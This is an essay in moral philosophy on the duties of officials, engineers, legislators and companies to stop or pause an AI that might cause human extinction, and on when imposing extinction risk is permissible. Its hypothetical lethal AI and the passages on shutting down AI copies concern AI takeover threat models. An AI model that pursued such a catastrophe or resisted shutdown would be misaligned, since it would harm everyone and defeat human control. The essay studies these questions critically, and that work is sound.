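In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that he must wade in, even though it would muddy his clothes. Singer concluded that we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. This might require people to give to famine relief until they were almost as poor as those they were helping. Most deontologists accept only a limited duty of rescue, which requires a person to save a stranger from grave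 danger if he can do so without too great a sacrifice. Woollard thinks the duty can require a sacrifice as great as a broken arm. The law often requires less. England has no general duty to rescue strangers, though in Germany it is a crime not to help in an emergency when helping would be reasonable.

The limit rises with what is at stake. A woman in new shoes need not wade into a canal to retrieve a stranger's hat, but she must do so to save the stranger from drowning. Whether the limit also rises with the number of people in danger is more controversial. Someone who refuses to add up different people's losses might say that she need not sacrifice more to save a thousand drowning people than to save one. Even on that view, the official has a poor excuse, because avoiding an awkward week doesn't justify letting even one person die, and each of the 8.2 billion could make that complaint against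 him.

Now suppose stopping the AI costs him more. A company has applied to deploy an AI that will kill everyone thirty days after deployment, and he can veto the application. If he does, his minister will sack him and he will lose £820,000 in salary and pension. To test whether this is too much, suppose he must give up to £5,000 to save one stranger, and this limit grows only tenfold whenever the number of people grows a thousandfold. He must then give up to £5,000 × ∛*n* to save *n* people.

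| People saved (*n*) | Most he must give up |
|---|---|
| 1 | £5,000 |
| 1,000 | £50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | £500,000 |
| 8.2 billion | about £10 million |

He must therefore veto the deployment, even on a rule that values each life at an average of about an eighth of a penny. The figures are invented, but a rule would have to value lives even less than this to excuse him. He might be excused if there were a fixed limit on the sacrifice required of him, however many lives were at stake. Fitzpatrick, for example, thought we cannot be morally required to give up our own lives. Losing £820,000 falls far short of that limit, but the limit might excuse an official who knew that a veto would get him killed.

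### The official's own death

How much a rescuer sacrifices is the difference between how his life goes if he helps and how it goes if he doesn't. A man who lets a stranger drown goes on living, but if the official stands by, the AI will kill everyone and he will be dead in thirty days. Standing by therefore wouldn't secure his pension. He is better off vetoing the deployment, because he would lose his job but live.

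Even if the company will have him shot for vetoing, he loses only the thirty days he had left. People who think that nobody has to die for strangers usually have in mind a rescuer who would otherwise live. It is much harder to believe that he may let everyone else die, including his own family, to keep his last month. He could say that his life is his to throw away, but he can waive only his own claim to be saved, just as a passenger in a leaking lifeboat who doesn't mind drowning still has to help bail for the sake of the others.

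In a few cases, the sacrifice required can still excuse someone who could stop the AI from doing so. If he has a place in a sealed shelter and would outlive everyone else, he would lose as much by dying to stop the AI as any other rescuer would by dying. If the company would torture him for stopping it, he might reasonably prefer to live a peaceful month and then die. And if he thinks the danger is slight, he has to weigh the certain loss of his job against a small chance of dying, as most real officials would have to.

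### Duties of office and profession

The official also accepted a post that exists partly to prevent such harm, and other people rely on him to do it. When a lifeguard is on duty, parents watch their children less closely, and strong swimmers leave rescues to the lifeguard. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning child may therefore leave the child worse off than if there had been no lifeguard, because someone else might have been watching.

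A person's job can therefore require more of them than the ordinary duty of rescue does. Firefighters have to accept risks that passers-by may refuse. An official who licenses fishing boats has no special duty concerning data centres, but he still has the ordinary duty of rescue.

If his minister orders the official to approve the AI's deployment, the order gives him no reason to do so. Civil servants have to carry out many policies they think foolish, but a government has no more authority than a majority of voters to have peaceful citizens killed.

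Some professions have similar duties. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to put the public's safety, health and welfare first. Most people who write AI software have no engineering licence that could be revoked, but the main reason for the code applies to them too, because they understand dangers that outsiders cannot see.

An employee who speaks up may lose her job, but a law can reduce that risk. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities in Congress might support protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and requiring incidents to be reported. Such a law would weaken an employee's excuse for keeping quiet.

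Some employees of AI companies have already spoken publicly. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) names two who endorsed the bill, a safety researcher at OpenAI and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. Their example is weak evidence that speaking up is safe, because employees who expected to lose their jobs would have been less likely to endorse it.

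### When nobody can do it alone

Most people could not stop an AI by themselves. Suppose a car has rolled onto a cyclist, and it will take all five strangers at a bus stop to lift it. Each can truthfully say that he would achieve nothing alone. If that were a good excuse, all five could let the cyclist die without anyone having done wrong. The American philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to act together when it is obvious what they need to do. When it isn't obvious, she thought they could be responsible for failing to organise themselves. Each stranger should therefore lift if the others will, and somebody should start by calling on the rest to help.

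AI company employees spoke out in July 2026 in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reported on it on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and a later copy of the letter has 1,171 signatories. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research.

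The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an actual slowdown. That is sensible for people who are unsure how dangerous AI will be, but someone who knew that AI would kill everyone should ask for far more. Some signatories could also do more than others besides signing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed, and they have far more say over their companies' research than a junior engineer does.

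Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that a company that holds back a model gives its rivals time to win over its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

A company that excuses launching an AI by pointing to its competitors must be assuming that the AI probably won't kill everyone. If five companies all knew that launching it would kill everyone, none could gain by launching first, because no customers would be left.

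Legislators also depend on one another. According to Wiblin, the Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat supported an AI bill, an override could need eleven more senators and as many as forty more representatives. Each of the eleven could say that her vote would be useless without the other ten, but the strangers at the bus stop could say the same. The president can sign a bill without anyone's help, so he is much more like the official with the veto.

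### What slowing down has cost so far

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the pause had a "real competitive cost". On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company was delaying training its next model by at least six weeks. He will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety or security by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

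These companies can evidently withstand a delay of a few weeks, but that is weak evidence that they could withstand stopping for good. However, OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender humanity's control over its future.

Several stronger measures are still only proposals:

- Amodei asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also wants the government to have the power to block models it deems unsafe, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports.
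- Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He admits that the world cannot wait for their summit in November 2027.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence. It is still in committee, and Sanders intends to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

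*AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, notes that by the start of December the United States had passed no new AI laws since Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Calling for a law is better than doing nothing, but someone who has a veto and knows that an AI will kill everyone has to use it, not just give a speech about the need for vetoes.

### Wanting humanity to end

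Suppose three officials each leave the AI running. Hugo is a successionist and wants it to replace humanity. Joan is afraid of losing her job. Imran doubts that the AI is dangerous.

The doctrine of double effect might seem to separate them. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some civilians nearby will die, may be acting permissibly. A pilot who kills the same number of civilians to frighten the rest is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version with four conditions:

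- The act itself is good or at least neutral.
- The person does not want the bad effect.
- The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
- The good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.

If the doctrine of double effect covers omissions too, it doesn't permit Hugo to stand by, because he wants humanity to end. Joan doesn't want anyone to die, but keeping her job isn't important enough to justify letting everyone die. A doctor likewise can't justify treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying he only meant to relieve the pain. Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must also accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. Joan fails this requirement too, because she could at least have called a braver colleague.

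Whether Imran is to blame depends on why he doubts the danger. He may not be if he read the evidence carefully and reached a reasonable but mistaken conclusion, but he is no better than Joan if he didn't open the file because he preferred not to know.

It is harder to say whether Hugo acts worse than Joan. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon both argued that intentions don't usually determine whether an act is permissible. An official deciding whether to cut the power should think about the AI, the people in danger and the drawbacks of a shutdown, not about his own motives. This seems correct. Hugo and Joan have the same duty for the same reasons, and both fail to fulfil it.

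But Hugo is more to blame, and it is more dangerous to leave him in office. Joan would give the instruction if the minister promised that she could keep her job, but no such promise would move Hugo. If a technician were already walking towards the switch, Joan would be relieved and Hugo might try to stop him. Hugo's excuse is also weaker on Quinn's account, because someone who leaves a machine running for the sake of what it will do may be doing harm through it.

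Hugo could reply that he only wants the AIs to flourish, and regrets that people will die. It is hard to separate a harm that someone merely foresees from one so close to his plan that he must intend it, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. One test is whether Hugo would be pleased if the AIs flourished and everybody lived. If he would be disappointed, he wants people gone. If he would be pleased, the deaths may be a side effect, but he still needs a benefit large enough to justify allowing them, and creating happy beings is not plausibly such a benefit.

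Nor could Hugo excuse himself by claiming to defer to the universe, since it has no will and he has a switch he could use. Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of accelerating AI, makes this kind of appeal when he says, as quoted in AI Frontiers, that "we should follow the 'will of the universe.'"

### The developers' rights

Stopping an AI can also mean coercing the people who own it. In the official's case, the owners would die too, so stopping them leaves them better off. But this benefit alone doesn't justify coercion, just as a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even to save the patient's life. The justification has to come from protecting the other people the AI would kill.

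People may usually use force to defend others if the threat is wrongful, the force is necessary to stop it, and the harm done is proportionate. Cutting the power to an AI that would otherwise cause human extinction easily meets these conditions. Owning a kiln does not give a potter the right to burn down the street, and the fire brigade may break her door to put out the fire. If she could not have known that the kiln was faulty, the town might owe her compensation for the door. A developer who had every reason to think his AI was safe might have a similar claim.

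Because the force must be necessary, the official should use the gentlest method that will work. He should not have the building seized if an order to shut down is enough, or have anyone hurt if cutting the power is enough. Jeff McMahan holds that people who are morally responsible for a wrongful threat can be liable to defensive harm. That might include a developer who knowingly launched a lethal AI, but not a cleaner at the data centre.

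None of this would justify a private person attacking AI researchers today. Nobody knows that a particular system will kill everyone, killing one researcher would not stop the others, and there are still lawful ways to slow AI down.

The Sanders–Casar bill would use a good deal of coercion. Until a new federal department had written safety rules, companies could not train or modify any system that takes at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The department could also order dangerous systems to be disconnected or disabled, and some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to twenty years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

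These measures would be proportionate if needed to stop an AI that would otherwise kill everyone. But the threshold is based on computing power, not danger, so the pause would also restrict developers whose systems threaten nobody. Supporters can reply that nobody can reliably tell which systems those are. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Similarly, a port may quarantine all of a ship's passengers for a week, even when some are healthy, because it doesn't yet know which.

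Others fear what regulation would do. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can absorb its fixed costs and small ones can't. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks centralised control of AI is the biggest danger. These are reasons to write laws carefully, and perhaps to avoid some laws, but they don't justify the official in leaving a lethal AI running.

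### Lost benefits and foreign rivals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits, but says he would stop if he came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Some opponents of a pause estimate that delaying medical progress by a decade could cause about a billion premature deaths.

If that is right, stopping AI might prevent a rescue that other people were about to carry out, which some philosophers consider worse than merely allowing harm. In the official's case, however, the AI will kill those billion patients along with everyone else, so they lose nothing if he stops it. Medical benefits are a serious objection only when the AI might not kill everyone. Even then, the loss may be smaller than it sounds, because people could, as Rodriguez notes, keep using existing AI while companies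 stopped building more powerful systems.

The official might also say that stopping one AI is futile because another country will build the same thing. If he is right, he can only delay the deaths, but even a short delay matters a lot because everyone on Earth would live that much longer.

He may also be wrong about the other country. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. A slowdown in the United States would give them less to follow. These are one analyst's estimates, but they are a good reason not to assume that slowing down is pointless.

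### The AI's rights

Shutting down a conscious AI might wrong the AI itself. If it is a moral agent and has chosen to kill everyone, it has no better complaint than a human attacker would. If it is conscious but not responsible for what it does, it is more like what Nozick called an innocent threat. In his example, a man thrown down a well will crush the person at the bottom unless that person destroys him with a ray gun. Philosophers disagree about whether the person at the bottom may fire. An outsider might have no right to choose between two lives, but the official would be choosing between the AI and eight billion people.

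A threshold deontologist could still face a problem if many copies of the AI are running. If killing one innocent person is permissible only when it saves a thousand, saving 8.2 billion people would justify killing at most 8.2 million. Suppose ten million copies are running, each is a separate person, and shutting them down would kill them all. The threshold would then seem to rule out shutting the AI down.

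However, the official may not need to kill any of them. If he keeps the files from which the copies run, somebody could restart them later, so switching them off would be more like anaesthetising them. The same requirement to use the gentlest method gives him a reason to pause a conscious AI instead of deleting it.

A rule that allows killing bystanders only when enough lives are at stake also need not protect copies of the AI that are taking part in the attack. Copies that are only teaching children French are bystanders, and someone who could stop the AI should leave them running if he can. If he can't separate them from the rest, he may pause them all, but he would owe the French teachers a restart as soon as it was safe.

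## Imposing a risk of extinction instead of a certainty

The official in the opening case knows that the AI will kill everyone. No AI company claims to know that about its own system, and few people at these companies want anyone dead. A company that releases an AI with a 1% chance of causing extinction will probably kill nobody. Its chief executive could say that people have a right not to be killed but no right to perfect safety.

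Suppose a man finds a stranger asleep, loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, holds the gun to her head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and she sleeps through it and never finds out. He has not killed her, but nearly everyone thinks he has wronged her, and she would have no complaint against him if rights had no bearing on risk.

Forbidding every risk of death would be no better, because nobody could drive to work. Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that deontologists would therefore find it hard to oppose advanced AI without hypocrisy. He points out that drivers sometimes run people over, and that someone who plays outside might catch a disease that ends up causing extinction. He is right that the existence of a risk doesn't by itself settle whether an act is permissible. But a deontologist can drive to work and still object to the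 man on the train without hypocrisy, though they have to explain how the two cases differ.

How large the AI risk seems depends on how one describes it. A 1% chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths, roughly as many as in the Second World War. That figure is an average of two outcomes, a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 99% chance that nobody does. Yet each person's own risk is only 1%, about what climbers accept on Everest.

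### A right against risk

Perhaps people have a right not to be exposed to the risk itself. Under the current law of negligence, people cannot sue someone who carelessly endangered them but did not harm them. The legal scholars Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, want to change this, arguing that exposing another person to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk wrongs that person whatever happens next. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek has suggested that it does so by taking away safe options. For example, a man who hides a trap on a footpath takes away a safe route from his neighbour, even if she always happens to walk the other way.

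On this view, a company that releases an AI with an unreasonable risk of causing extinction wrongs 8.2 billion people on the day of release, even if the AI turns out to be harmless. If the risk is 1%, each person can complain about her own 1% chance of being killed, but nobody can complain about the 82 million expected deaths, because no individual bears that combined risk.

Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on how large it is and who benefits from it. At recent American death rates, a ten-mile drive has roughly a one in eight million chance of killing someone, and most of the people it endangers also benefit from roads. A 1% chance that an AI kills everyone is about 80,000 times greater, and far more people would die. That would be an unreasonable risk to impose for better software. It is less clearly unreasonable if the AI would probably cure a disease that is going to kill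 the person bearing the risk, so a right against unreasonable risk does not settle the matter until we know what the risk is for.

### A probability threshold

Another answer is to ignore risks below some cut-off. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. But Häggström would have no objection if the chance were 10<sup>−30</sup>, so there must be a cut-off somewhere in between.

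The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. A 1% risk would be within his limit, but 10,000 times higher than a limit of one in a million. Even a one in a million chance of killing everyone means 8,200 expected deaths. Häggström is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, but he thinks a figure like that deserves serious weight. He says only that his own limit is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also thinks it is up to developers to show that the risk is small.

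A single probability cut-off for permissible risks can't be right for every kind of harm. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) describes someone who is about to press a button for a modest benefit, when the chance that it will kill one person is just under the cut-off. He then learns that the button has the same chance of killing a million people instead. He obviously needs to reconsider, but a fixed cut-off would still permit him to press the button.

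Small risks also add up. If every new AI model has a separate 2% chance of causing extinction, each release satisfies Aaronson's limit, but after 35 releases humanity is more likely to be extinct than not. A sensible cut-off would have to cover a whole series of releases and fall as more lives are at stake. If it fell in proportion to the number of lives, it would amount to a limit on expected deaths, and someone who may take a one in a million risk of killing one person could take only about a one in eight quadrillion risk of killing everyone.

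### Consent to risk

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accuses AI companies of imposing a risk of extinction and governments of allowing it. Business Recorder's *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* reports his view that governments are letting the companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he calls a total dereliction of duty. The newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As quotes him as adding that the companies are doing this "without our permission".

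Whether it is wrong to expose people to a risk depends heavily on whether they consented to it. A climber on Everest has chosen to accept a 1% risk of death. Nobody has made a comparable choice about AI, and nobody can escape extinction by moving to a remote island. Buying a chatbot subscription doesn't count as consenting to that risk for oneself, let alone for other people.

The Manhattan Project took a similar risk before AI companies did. Some of its physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The three who studied the question thought it very unlikely, but according to Häggström they still called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The first test went ahead in July 1945, and the public had no say in it.

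Requiring everyone's consent, however, would let any one person veto a dam or a railway. Häggström accepts that the medical standard of individual consent does not suit projects that affect whole societies. He asks instead for democratic consent from voters who understand the dangers.

A majority cannot consent to death on behalf of a minority, but a vote can justify imposing some risk of death. Majorities do this routinely, for example by raising a speed limit. Suppose 99% of the world votes to accept a 1% risk of extinction. The other 82 million people would face that risk against their will, and the expected number of deaths among them would be 820,000. A higher speed limit imposes a far smaller risk on the people who voted against it.

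### Justifying a risk before and after the event

A contractualist has to decide whose complaint counts. On the ex ante version, a risk must be justifiable to each person given her prospects beforehand, while on the ex post version it must be justifiable to the people it actually harms. If a vaccine kills one child in a million but prevents a disease that would kill one in a thousand, every child has better prospects with it, which is enough to justify it on the ex ante version. On the ex post version, the child whom the vaccine kills has a complaint as serious as that of a child who would have died of the disease.

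The ex ante version is surprisingly lenient towards AI. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% chance of immediate death shortens life expectancy by about five months. If AI would probably give her more than five months of extra life in other ways, she gains on average, and on this version the total of 82 million expected deaths is no objection.

Taken strictly, the ex post version is far too severe. It would forbid driving, because any car journey might kill a pedestrian, whose complaint would be much stronger than the driver's reason for going out. A defender can discount the complaint by the chance that anybody will end up having it. But suppose a factory's fumes give each person on Earth an independent 1% chance of dying. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as with the AI. However, the fumes are practically certain to kill about 82 million people, so the complaint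 against the factory counts in full, while the complaint against the AI counts for only a hundredth as much. The discount therefore makes the AI much easier to justify than the factory, which is hard to believe when the AI is the one that might kill everybody.

MacAskill and Mogensen use a case from Kamm to argue that imposing a risk of death can be wrong even if it improves everyone's prospects. A town considers buying an ambulance whose on-board AI will stop it from braking for a pedestrian whenever braking would lead to the deaths of more than one patient inside. If everyone is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival, but buying it still seems wrong. MacAskill and Mogensen say it would seem just as wrong if the town wanted the ambulance for its efficiency and the law required all vehicles to drive themselves, so its seeming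 wrong does not depend on the town using the machine to do what a human driver may not.

The table shows how each answer treats the two figures.

| Answer | Each person's 1% risk | 82 million expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Right against risk | Wrongs her if it is unreasonable, even if she lives | Irrelevant |
| Fixed cut-off | Acceptable if the cut-off is above 1% | Irrelevant |
| Cut-off that falls as more lives are at stake | Far too high | The reason the cut-off is so low |
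| Consent | Acceptable if she has agreed to it | Those among people who refused still need a justification |
| Ex ante | Acceptable if she stands to gain enough | Irrelevant |
| Ex post, with the discount | Counts as the loss of her life, discounted by the chance that anyone dies | Irrelevant |

### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and a superintelligent AI might find cures. On this view, forgoing superintelligence isn't safe either, because everyone now alive would still die.

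His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, that would rise to about 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that the AI kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *p* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the same formula would give a limit of about 33%.

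Bostrom's other models allow for waiting while AI becomes safer. They usually favour a delay of no more than a few years, and often a short pause between developing the technology and fully deploying it. He considers only people alive now, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the LessWrong forum, a critic predicted that people would use the paper to argue for going faster anyway. One reply was that the focus on existing people was worth investigating because it might be one part of a more plausible view.

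In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and some of his models allow for such caution. But if people are more cautious than the models assume, launching the AI for their own good would be paternalism, as Häggström says. Unlike surgical patients, people who want the AI launched can't take the risk without imposing it on everyone else.

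A gain in average life expectancy is also not enough to justify killing people. Bostrom notes that *p* could stand more generally for the share of people expected to die. Suppose a machine would certainly kill 97% of humanity, chosen at random, and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, and each person's prospects would be the same as in a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone. But the machine would kill about 7.95 billion people so that 246 million others could live longer, and hardly anyone would think it permissible to switch it on. Bostrom's simple model, which leaves out a great deal, was never meant to show that doing so would be permissible.

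### Weighing a risk of killing against deaths one allows

The argument for launching is much stronger at a 1% risk of extinction, which amounts to 82 million expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion. At about 170,000 deaths a day, that many people die in roughly 16 months. If launching the AI would end all of those daily deaths more than 16 months sooner, it would reduce the expected number of deaths, and a consequentialist who cared only about that number would launch it.

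Deontologists treat the two kinds of death differently, because the company would be killing the 82 million but only allowing people to die of cancer or old age. Suppose that waiting a year would halve the risk from 1% to 0.5%. Waiting would prevent 41 million expected killings, but about 62 million people would die in the meantime whom the AI might have saved. If both kinds of death count equally, the company should launch now. But if killing someone is more than about one and a half times as hard to justify as letting someone die, it should wait. Most deontologists think the difference is much greater.

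The earlier threshold for killing some people to save others gives a limit on the risk. Suppose the AI will either kill everyone or save everyone, and that each expected killing requires *k* expected rescues. The risk *p* is then acceptable only if

(1 − *p*) ÷ *p* ≥ *k*,

which means that *p* can be at most 1 ÷ (*k* + 1). If *k* is 5, the limit is about 17%. If *k* is 1,000, it is about 0.1%, and a 1% risk is ten times too high. All of these limits are far below 97%, even though they assume that a successful AI would save every person alive.

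One could object that this is too strict, because the same people would face the danger and enjoy the cure. We often let a doctor take a bigger risk with a patient for that patient's own sake than for someone else's. But an early launch would not benefit everyone equally. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have more to gain. A woman of 90 may not live another year, while a healthy boy of ten almost certainly will. Launching now instead of next year puts the boy in greater danger mainly for the sake of people like her, and he has not agreed to it. In that respect the company is more like Foot's driver than a surgeon.

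Risks to some people can be worth taking to save others. An ambulance carrying a dying patient may go through a red light, although this slightly endangers pedestrians. But the danger to them is far smaller than the danger to the patient, and a good driver slows down at the crossing.

### The paralysis argument

If doing harm is so much harder to justify than allowing it, even when the harm is only possible, ordinary life may be impossible to justify. MacAskill and Mogensen, who published the final version of their paper in 2021, argue roughly as follows:

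1. Almost everything a person does will cause some deaths in the distant future and prevent others, and she can't foresee which.
2. The reasons against causing deaths are stronger than the reasons for preventing them.
3. If she does as little as possible, she merely allows whatever deaths follow.
4. These unforeseeable effects matter more than the foreseeable ones, because they involve far more people.
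5. So she should do as little as possible.

The first step relies on the earlier point that even a trip to the shops can change who is born. If a woman driving to the supermarket delays someone who conceives a child later that day, even by a few milliseconds, the delay is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. That child will in turn affect who is born next. Some of the people who exist because of the woman's trip will cause fatal crashes. Others will be safer drivers than the people who would have existed in their place, so the trip will also save lives. MacAskill and Mogensen think the deaths caused and the deaths prevented could each eventually reach the thousands or perhaps even the millions.

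The second step goes a little beyond the doctrine of doing and allowing. Foot's driver would do harm by running over the man on the road, but he would also actively save five people. To explain why he must stop, MacAskill and Mogensen follow Kagan in adding that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them. They then imagine magic dice that earn anyone who rolls them a dollar. A low total will save a life and a high total will kill someone, and the person rolling has no idea which is more likely. On standard deontological views, she ought not to roll. Driving to the supermarket for milk seems to be a similar gamble, since the milk is a small benefit like the dollar.

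She might try to restore the balance by claiming that it is better to save lives herself than to allow others to be saved. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a case in which she can use a single vial of medicine to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five. She should obviously let the five be saved, so saving people herself does not have the special weight she claims.

It also doesn't help her much that the deaths come about through other people's choices, since that does not excuse an arms dealer who supplies a murderous dictator. Nor can she excuse herself by saying that she has no idea how her trip would lead to a death. In another of MacAskill and Mogensen's examples, a magician invites someone to press a button on a sealed box. Nobody knows how the machine inside works, but a man in the front row will die if the button is pressed. Whoever presses it has killed him, and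 the same would be true of engineers who launched an AI knowing that it would kill people but not understanding how it worked.

One might question the third step, since sitting still doesn't always count as allowing harm, as Bennett's case of the man on the woman's chest shows. MacAskill and Mogensen accept this, so they are not certain that their argument requires people to sit still. If it doesn't, they expect it to require something almost as unattractive, such as never making plans.

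They do not believe anyone should live like this. They think the argument shows that something is wrong with the usual deontological principles, unless deontologists accept a very demanding way out. A person is permitted to act if she is trying to improve the long-run future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction, because she has a reason on the same scale as the unforeseeable harms. But that would justify only a life devoted to such work, not an ordinary trip to buy milk.

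### Unruh's reply

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defends a less demanding reply, which also seemed to help parents answer the antinatalist. On this view, the constraint against doing harm applies only to acts that increase someone's ex ante risk of suffering harm.

In forty years, a baby who lives near the supermarket might die in a crash with a driver who exists only because of the woman's trip. But the trip is just as likely to prevent the baby's death in a crash, so as far as anyone can tell, the baby's chance of dying on the roads in forty years is the same whether the woman drives or stays at home. The special bar on doing harm therefore doesn't apply to these distant effects, and the woman may make the trip. The bar does apply to the small extra danger she creates for pedestrians on her way there, so she has to drive carefully.

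The reply does not help a company that releases an AI with a 1% chance of killing everyone. The release raises the baby's chance of being killed by that AI from zero to 1%, and does the same to everyone else. The company may not know how the AI would kill them, but it knows that it has put them in greater danger, so the prohibition on doing harm applies in full.

The company might answer that it has reduced the baby's overall risk, because the AI will probably cure diseases that would otherwise kill her. If only her total risk of an early death matters, Unruh's principle might not count against the company. But then it would not count against the town for buying Kamm's ambulance either, since the ambulance makes everyone safer overall. That is a good reason to consider each kind of danger separately. The ambulance increases everyone's risk of being run over, and the AI increases everyone's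 risk of being killed by an AI.

This depends on how we divide up the dangers. The woman's trip arguably increases the baby's risk of dying in a crash with someone who exists only because of the trip, but if the woman stays at home, the baby faces a similar risk from people who exist only because the woman stayed, so the two risks cancel out. If the company doesn't release the AI, the baby may still die of a disease, but the company will not have given it to her.

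A careful company may have a better defence. Suppose its AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and a rival is about to release one with a 3% chance. If releasing the safer AI would stop the rival from releasing its own, it would reduce everyone's risk from 3% to 1%. But if the rival releases its AI anyway, and the two dangers are independent, the total risk rises to almost 4%. The company therefore needs good evidence that its release would prevent the rival's.
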